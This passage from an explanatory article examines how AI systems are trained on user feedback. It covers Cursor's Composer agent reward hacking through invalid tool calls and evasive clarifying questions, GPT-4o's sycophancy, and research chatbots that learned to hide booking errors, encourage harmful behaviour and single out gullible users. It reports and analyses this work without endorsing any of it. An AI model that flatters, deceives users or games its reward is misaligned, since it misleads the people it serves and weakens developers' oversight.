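Cursor could reweight programmers' responses to the earlier model's suggestions, much as search engines correct clicks for position. But large weights add noise, and reweighting can't show how programmers would have responded to suggestions that model never made.

Jackson and colleagues release a new version to users, collect their responses, update the model and release it again. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Most AI companies instead train on fixed datasets or paid raters' judgments and release a new model every few months.

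The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. People therefore accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old acceptance rate was 25%, for example, accepted suggestions went from 250 out of 1,000 to 253 out of 790, and rejected ones fell from 750 to 537. The main benefit was fewer rejected suggestions, which is a real improvement if they are distracting, but the figures don't show that the accepted code got any better.

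### From single edits to whole tasks

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor was using a similar approach for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands at a user's request. Companies usually train such agents on simulated programming tasks. A simulation can reproduce the computer quite accurately, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate, so Cursor also wanted to learn from real users.

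Users' responses are a noisy signal, so each round uses billions of tokens from interactions with the current model. Cursor converts the responses into rewards, updates the model and runs a set of tests to check that it hasn't become worse. The process takes about five hours.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. These gains are small, and Cursor gives no margins of error. An edit that stays in the code is probably better evidence than a single press of the Tab key, but a mistake can also stay because nobody noticed it.

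Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work, a problem called reward hacking. To read a file or run a command, the agent has to send a correctly formatted instruction called a tool call. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer received no negative reward for them. It did receive a negative reward when it attempted a task and failed, so it began making invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

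The other failure was harder to recognise because it involved clarifying questions, which are useful when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. The reward did not penalise asking too many questions, and without a correction Composer would have edited far less. Cursor noticed the problem because it was monitoring how often Composer made edits, and it then changed the reward.

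Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with real users but also harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Cursor found unexpected reward hacking when it trained Composer 2.5 on simulated tasks at a large scale. Real users want their work done and will complain, but only about failures they notice. Code that looks finished but breaks a month later may still earn a good reward. Chatbot developers have a similar problem when they train on approval ratings.

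Most users currently respond to Composer's edits within an hour. Cursor expects agents to work for longer without supervision. It would then get fewer responses, but users would be judging a finished piece of work. That could make the signal more informative, though users would also have more code to check.

### Acceptance and the feeling of productivity

The best-known evidence that acceptance measures usefulness comes from GitHub. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, matched survey answers from 2,047 Copilot users with about four weeks of their usage data. Users rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the ratings into a productivity score.

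Of all the measures the researchers tried, acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with this score, but at 0.24 it was still weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation between users. The share of accepted suggestions that remained unchanged after 30 seconds had a correlation of 0.06, and after ten minutes the correlation was zero. This surprised the researchers, who had expected suggestions that people later deleted to be a waste of time. They concluded that a rough draft can be more helpful than a correct but obvious line. If so, Cursor's measure of whether edits persist may miss some of the agent's value, although Cursor is measuring much larger edits.

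Ziegler and colleagues warned that people can feel productive without being productive, and cited a small study in which people liked Copilot but didn't finish tasks measurably faster. They also advised against judging quality by acceptance rate alone, because cutting suggestions in half would raise it.

*The RealHumanEval* (2024) compared acceptance rates with the time people spent on programming tasks. People worked faster with CodeLlama-34b than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b, but accepted only 5% of its suggestions, compared with 9% of the smaller model's. That difference could be due to chance, but GPT-3.5, which also saved time compared with CodeLlama-7b, had a significantly higher acceptance rate of 15%. Participants' comments indicated that CodeLlama-34b's suggestions may have lacked context, and its chat responses were also slightly slower. A company choosing between the two CodeLlama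 models by acceptance rate would probably have picked the one that saved less time.

### What happened to working speed

A link between acceptance and felt productivity means much less if people can't judge their own speed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether they can in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with models from early 2025.

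Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had saved them 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. On a task that would take an hour without AI, they would believe they had spent 48 minutes when they had spent about 71. The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about the effect of AI.

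The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and more than half often had to make major changes to it. Reviewing and cleaning up this code took about 9% of their time. Under Mozannar and colleagues' formula, a 44% acceptance rate still wastes time if checking an output takes more than 44% of the time an accepted one saves. An acceptance rate that would look excellent for short suggestions can therefore be too low for larger ones.

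The trial shows that people can use a tool for many hours and still be wrong about whether it saves them time. It doesn't show that Cursor's Tab training failed, because the trial predates the new Tab model and participants mostly used Cursor's chat and agent features. The programmers also knew their large, complex projects unusually well, so the AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer. Some found working with AI less tiring, which might be worth some extra time.

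AI tools have improved considerably since then, and METR (2026) repeated the experiment, starting in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had taken part before, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new participants, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out zero effect.

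METR thinks the actual time savings were probably larger. Some people refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse. Recording time had also become difficult because people often worked on something else while an agent was running.

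Usage logs can overstate the benefits of AI. METR (2026) estimated time savings from the coding transcripts of seven of its staff and warned that the result was probably too high, partly because the transcripts left out everything people did without AI. Cursor's data has a similar gap because it comes only from people who still find the product worth using.

Self-reports give much larger numbers. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much AI increased the value of their work, respondents gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building a dashboard that a project doesn't need. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew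 how badly people had misjudged AI's effect in the first trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which programmers with AI tools wrote much more code, but without a matching increase in new software releases. Programmers can therefore accept an assistant's suggestions, and even keep more of its code, while much of the delay in releasing software remains in other parts of the work.

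Giving everyone the same task and measuring the result avoids both self-reports and selective choice of tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make an AI training script run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older one achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two models rather than AI with no AI, so it doesn't directly update the 2025 result. But the same design could test Cursor's signal by checking whether the model version with the higher acceptance rate also helps people reach a better result sooner.

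## ChatGPT and Meta AI: training on approval

Programmers who accept bad code often find out when the program fails, but someone who asks a chatbot who was right in a quarrel may never learn whether the answer was good. They can only rate how it seemed at the time. In April 2025, OpenAI gave such ratings a new role in training ChatGPT. Three days after releasing the resulting model, the company began withdrawing it because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

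### How small changes add up

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, came out on 2 May 2025 and explained in more detail how the company trains and tests its models.

The model first learns from a large body of text, then from ideal answers written by people or by other models. During the next stage, reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the answers that the model writes. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

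OpenAI hasn't published the weights or the formula that combines them. The simplest formula would be a weighted sum:

total reward = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *wₙrₙ*

Here each *r* is the score from one signal and each *w* is that signal's weight.

Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer points out the flaws, and a flattering one praises the idea. The main reward signal puts the candid answer 0.20 points ahead. OpenAI then adds a reward based on thumbs-up ratings, with half the weight of the main signal. This reward puts the flattering answer 0.30 ahead before weighting. Another change to the training happens to favour the flattering answer by 0.08.

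| Changes to the training | Lead of the candid answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Thumbs-up reward only | 0.05 |
| Other change only | 0.12 |
| Both | −0.03 |

Engineers who tested either change alone would find that the candid answer still scored higher. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, and training keeps making it more likely. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI does test many small adjustments separately before combining them into one model. It suspects that something like this happened in April.

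### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes, including changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

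OpenAI was much more certain about what it had changed than about which change caused the problem:

| What OpenAI reported as fact | What it suspected |
|---|---|
| The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic | Several changes may have caused this in combination |
| The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | The changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check |
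| User feedback can favour agreeable answers | The feedback probably made the shift larger |
| Memory of earlier conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse | Nothing further: it had no evidence that memory does so in general |

The most direct way to find the cause would be to train the same model again without the new reward and compare the two, but neither account reports such a test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a more definite explanation. It reports that OpenAI's teams examined the ingredients of the update and concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked, but it doesn't describe how they reached this conclusion.

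It's also unclear how new the use of ratings was. In its first account, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but in its second, it described the reward based on that data as an addition. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on the second account, Willison was surprised that OpenAI apparently hadn't used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

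The new reward can't be the whole explanation, because the late March version that OpenAI replaced the April model with was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly blamed more than one recent update for making ChatGPT irritating and too flattering.

### Why the tests missed it

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs it on fixed sets of questions, checks its safety, has experts chat with it, and tries it on a small number of users. Results on the fixed tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, rather than harm to well-meaning users, such as when a chatbot praises someone's bad plan.

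A more basic weakness of the A/B test was that it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers. If people give higher ratings to flattery, a model trained on ratings will learn to flatter and then score better on a test that counts ratings. A larger test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion without correcting this bias, just as collecting more clicks doesn't correct position bias.

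OpenAI also looked at how people used the model. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users of the new version, known inside the company as HH, were more likely to come back every day. Bing and YouTube also treat return visits as a sign of satisfaction. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this works only if people can predict how much a visit will benefit them. People who believe a chatbot's praise may overestimate that benefit and keep returning.

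Only the experts who chatted with the model noticed something. OpenAI says that some of them thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But in the Times account, three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release, and a member of that team said the team had found HH too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Either way, OpenAI chose to trust good numbers over the unease of a few experts, which it later called the wrong decision.

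OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and complaints began almost immediately. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the March version, which took about a day.

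The public objected quickly to a model that test users had liked, possibly because a compliment seems deserved until people compare notes and find that the model praises everyone. The people who complained may also have been atypical. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and only a small and unusual group of them post about it online. Many others may have gone on enjoying the praise, so the complaints are poor evidence of how the average user felt, though they were still better evidence of the model's fault than the average rating was.

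### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and made-up facts, as reasons to block a release even when an A/B test looks good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to its experts' impressions, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even minor updates. In its first account, it said it would revise its use of feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but HH's success at bringing people back suggests that a longer-term signal can favour flattery too.

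OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. It scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common from the standard model than from GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

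These are large improvements, but OpenAI described the A/B figures as preliminary. The fixed test also resembles the training, since both score the model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy. A model can learn to avoid the flattery that the scorer detects while keeping subtler forms. The A/B figures have the same limitation if they rely on a similar scorer.

OpenAI continued to learn from users. GPT-5 came with a router, a system that decides which model answers each message. OpenAI trains the router on signals such as when users switch models and which answers they prefer, along with measurements of whether answers are correct.

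Some users found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI responded by making it say things like "good question" more often, and reported that this hadn't increased flattery in its internal tests (The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*). In October, OpenAI released another update for conversations with people in distress, developed with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update led to 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards.

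OpenAI still had commercial reasons to please users. That same month, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company watches whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. But when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This makes heavy use a doubtful measure of benefit, though it doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, since people who are already lonely may use a chatbot more.

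### Training on hearts at Meta

OpenAI's accounts don't show how the ratings alone affected the model. Researchers at Meta came closer to answering that question by training three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to users' approval (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*).

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. Han and colleagues describe this as implicit feedback, although someone who adds a heart means to express approval. They considered other signals, including thumbs-up ratings and the tone of the user's next message, and chose hearts partly because they were linked to later use. Among new users, a rise of 10 percentage points in the rate of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of using the chatbot in the second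 week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but cheerful people might both give more hearts and come back more often.

About one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, each with up to ten turns, to predict whether the chatbot's latest message would get one. They raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10% so that the model had enough to learn from. This inflates the predicted chance of a heart, but the model can still predict which of two answers is more likely to get one. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the message with the heart higher 85% of the time.

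Most of the examples without a heart aren't complaints. A user may have been happy with a message and moved on, much as a searcher may find the answer without clicking. The examples also came from different conversations, so the model rarely had two answers to the same question to compare. To measure the effect of this, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired answers and kept only one answer from each pair. A reward model trained on the single answers was only about 3% less accurate at choosing the better answer than one trained on the pairs.

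The reward model also predicted the results of A/B tests well. The researchers had tested ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to get hearts, on real users. Across these versions, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. This doesn't show that approval meant better answers.

### More hearts and more goodbyes

For the main experiment, the researchers trained a version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, with three rewards. One predicted how helpful trained annotators would find an answer, another penalised unsafe answers, and the third predicted hearts. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers, the relevant reward model picked the best, and training made answers like it more likely. A penalty kept the chatbot from drifting too far from the original model. The helpfulness and safety weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3,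 and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

Meta then assigned users at random to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to prompts designed to provoke them | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

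The 28% increase in hearts at the higher weight is clear. The 9.7% increase at the lower weight is less certain, because its confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one person can send many.

Han and colleagues say that their method can raise hearts by up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety. But the version with 28% more hearts had a helpfulness score 16% lower. That percentage is hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. The method used to train the helpfulness model gives its scores a clearer meaning, however. When two answers to the same prompt score *s*₁ and *s*₂, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first is

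1/(1 + e^−(*s*₁ − *s*₂))

If Meta reported the scores on their original scale, a difference of 0.25 means annotators would choose the answer from the version with no weight on hearts about 56 times in 100. At the lower weight, they would choose it about 52 times in 100. By this measure, the loss of helpfulness was modest.

Changes in the chatbot's tone were easier to see. It became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, although its answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so training on it did little to reward accuracy. The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom give hearts to refusals.

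The chatbot also started saying goodbye at odd moments. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Training therefore rewarded the goodbye, even though the hearts were a response to the whole conversation. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice to chat. In another, from the version with the highest weight, the user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their answers with a question about half as often.

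OpenAI's testers had the opposite complaint, that the model did too much to keep the conversation going. The two companies' signals differ both in what they express and in when people use them, and a model can learn from either. An engineer who knew only that a chatbot had learned from approval couldn't have predicted which of these habits it would develop.

Han and colleagues considered the lower weight a reasonable compromise. They also suggested counting hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness, which could keep the chatbot from losing useful content as its tone gets warmer. They didn't test this, and they didn't measure whether any version agreed with users' mistakes. Their experiment shows that rewarding approval changes a chatbot's manner and makes it somewhat less helpful. This makes OpenAI's suspicion more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

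### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what could happen if some users approve of answers that harm them. Two of the researchers, Carroll and Dragan, had earlier simulated recommenders that gained engagement by changing people's tastes. This time they trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users in four kinds of conversation:

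| Conversation | What led to good feedback | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a temptation, such as drug use or theft | Encouragement | To encourage the user and leave out the risks |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it | Not hearing about an error | To say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Doing it and having a good experience | To leave out the drawbacks, so that users did it more often |
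| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The researchers used another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write about 128,000 opening situations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, served as the chatbot. It also supplied the users' feedback, except in conversations about trying something harmful, where the researchers found its feedback unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini instead.

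The researchers trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from separate examples of good and bad answers. It suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it doesn't need two answers to the same question. In each round, the chatbot talked to users, and the researchers collected the conversations with especially good or bad feedback. They then trained the chatbot to respond more like it did in the highly rated conversations and less like it did in the poorly rated ones. They repeated this until the feedback stopped improving.

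The original chatbot had been through safety training and behaved well in almost all of these conversations. Within a few rounds it had learned the harmful behaviour, which then became more extreme. The method works only with answers the chatbot happens to produce and cannot search for tricks, so small differences between ordinary answers were enough to start the process. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

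### Targeting two users in a hundred

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. That is a reasonable assumption for the failed booking, because nobody can see the error. It is much less reasonable for people who talk about their temptations, since many of them would value honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore created two groups of simulated users. They gave the "gameable" users background information describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and described the others as independent. Only the gameable users rewarded harmful encouragement.

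Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Simple arithmetic explains why such a small group is enough. Suppose gameable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 30% of the time, while for everyone else the figures are 10% and 70%:

| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
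|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 69.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only gameable users | 70.4% |

As long as the chatbot can tell the groups apart, the last option always scores highest, and the size of the gameable group only affects the margin. Here the margin is 1.2 percentage points, which would look like a slight improvement in an A/B test even though every gameable user was now getting harmful advice.

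A chatbot needs some information about its users to single out the gameable ones. Training on paid raters' judgments is safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what pleases raters in general. A chatbot with a memory of past conversations has much more to go on. In the experiment, the exact clue didn't matter, and the chatbot singled out gameable users even when their descriptions didn't call them gullible.

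Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language, and when only 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference. Results on OpenAI's fixed tests had also looked good. General tests can miss harmful behaviour because they contain few of the situations in which it appears.

When the researchers asked the chatbot to think before answering, its written reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, although they hadn't trained it to reason about these conversations. They don't take this as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at its answer.

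### Remedies that backfired

The researchers tried two ways of preventing the problem. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm in the conversations about temptation, even when the safe examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy was working.

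The second was to have GPT-4o-mini check conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried several versions, including a strict filter that rated harm from 1 to 5 and one that used the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the conversations about temptation and politics, the filter detected most of the harmful answers, yet the chatbot still learned to give them, apparently from the borderline answers that passed the filter.

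In the failed booking example, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that the booking had succeeded. The chatbot then learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This also hid the error, and the filter didn't recognise it as harmful. Users who decide to stay at home may never suspect anything, whereas those falsely told that they are booked find out when they have no ticket.

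### How far simulated users support the conclusion

The experiment shows what this kind of training does when some users reward harmful answers. It can't show how many real people do this, because the researchers decided in advance that some users would do so. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough to cause concern, and they give several reasons to expect one. People like to hear that they are right, they rate an answer before its consequences arrive, and they can't see everything a chatbot does. A few may also deliberately reward bad behaviour.

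Some of the scenarios assume that users who try something harmful have a good experience and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly, which the researchers call unrealistic. In most of the experiments, the same small model played both the chatbot and the user, so the chatbot could have learned to exploit quirks of that model that people don't share.

In the experiment, user feedback was the only reward, and only the two remedies counteracted it. Meta and OpenAI combined user feedback with other rewards, and Meta's chatbot kept most of its helpfulness when user feedback had a moderate weight. Real feedback is also very sparse. If 2% of users are gameable and react as rarely as Meta's users, a million messages will produce about 20 hearts from them. A large company handles enough messages to collect many more, but these would be scattered over every subject people talk about, and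 it is unclear whether a model could learn to target gameable users from so little feedback.

A direct test would mean repeatedly training a chatbot on the reactions of vulnerable people to see whether it started to harm them, which would be hard to justify. Williams and colleagues instead cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human judgments led models to mislead real people about whether the models' answers to factual and coding questions were correct. This supports the general mechanism, but in a much lower-stakes setting. The evidence that models target a small group of people comes only from simulations.

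### Why people prefer flattering advice

Experiments with people can at least test the underlying assumption that users give higher ratings to answers that don't serve them well. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with advice about personal conflicts.

The researchers first checked how often chatbots take the user's side. The 11 models they tested, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged all of these writers to be at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

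Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effect of such answers. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum. They read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it, then wrote a message to the other person. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

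All outcomes used a seven-point scale. The table shows how much the ratings differed between people who got a flattering reply and those who got a critical one:

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
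| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on people's judgment were smaller in real conflicts than in imagined ones, but every difference in the table is statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis of the messages participants wrote, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

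Flattery influenced participants' judgment just as much when the reply was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a person, even though they trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower. A neutral tone did not reduce the effect either.

A system trained on these ratings would learn to flatter, much as one trained on patients' ratings could learn to recommend unnecessary antibiotics. Cheng and colleagues believe this has probably happened to commercial chatbots. Their experiments don't test that, because the researchers didn't train a model on the ratings. Chatbots could have learned to flatter from other parts of their training.

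The comparison also has a weakness, because without a neutral version of the chatbot it can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the researchers told one version of GPT-4o in the live chats to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. They had considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

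This matters most in the live chats, where participants described ambiguous conflicts and nobody had established who was at fault. Someone who had behaved well might reasonably give a low rating to a chatbot that condemned them, and an apology from that person wouldn't be an improvement. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because other people had already judged the behaviour wrong, but participants had no relationship of their own at stake. All three experiments measured what people intended to do after a single exchange, so they don't show whether anyone's relationships suffered.

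Asking users a better question might not solve the problem either. Cheng and colleagues found that many participants described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and that such comments were about equally common whichever version people had talked to.

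## WildChat: learning from users' next messages

Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings can lead to sycophancy, and the user's next message often contains more information than a rating. A user who writes "no, I wanted it in metric units" has rejected the answer and explained how to fix it. One who rephrases the question has probably rejected the answer too, like the Cornell library users who retyped a failed query, while one who writes "thanks, that worked" has approved it. These messages are mostly implicit feedback, and chatbot companies already have them in their logs.

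### A million public conversations

Chatbot companies rarely publish their logs, so much of the research on learning from users' next messages uses a public collection called WildChat. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

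The users weren't typical chatbot users. They had found a free service that didn't require an account. In a sample of English conversations, 62% of opening requests were for help with writing and only 7% were about code. More than 10% of the users' messages triggered at least one of two automatic toxicity filters.

Only about 41% of the conversations contain more than one user message, and the rest have no next message to learn from. A later release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used only the part before September 2024 to avoid huge spikes of activity that mostly weren't conversation.

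### How often users comment on an answer

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted comments on answers into five kinds. They first counted them by hand in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection from a website where people try out and compare chatbots. After removing offensive and non-English conversations, they had 223 conversations with more than one user message. They found 101 comments in 77 of them:

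| Kind of comment | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted…" | 37 |
| Asks for something that was missing | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, I wanted you to…" | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Approves | "Thank you" | 9 |

A language model searched the first 1,000 WildChat conversations with several user messages and found comments in 485 of them. That figure is uncertain because, in hand-checked conversations, the model found 58 of the 101 comments and raised 76 false alarms. It flagged a similar share of LMSYS conversations (454 of 1,000), so comments are probably about as common in both collections.

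In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 34 WildChat conversations in full. They found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages from users, and in 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth on. The sample is small, and their definition of feedback is broad. They count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, although the user may have been happy with the plot and thought of the labels afterwards. Many of the messages that these studies treat as complaints are requests for something more.

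Approval is rare in both collections. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found about 15 times as many negative comments as positive ones. They point out that correcting a chatbot can get the user a better answer, while thanking it has little practical use. Meta's hearts, by contrast, record approval but not complaints.

The few positive comments are also risky to learn from. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers earned praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the chatbot because it went along with a request it should have refused, or because they wanted it to go further. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would also reward it for going along with such requests.

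### Using the words of a complaint

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Mistral on answers that users had approved of. A human annotator preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 77% of comparisons. But the original had never been trained to hold a conversation, so almost any chat data would have helped. When the researchers trained it on randomly chosen conversations, GPT-4 preferred the result to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on approved answers. Adding negative examples to the approved answers raised the 78% to 79%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on any conversations at all, and only a few points from the users' comments.

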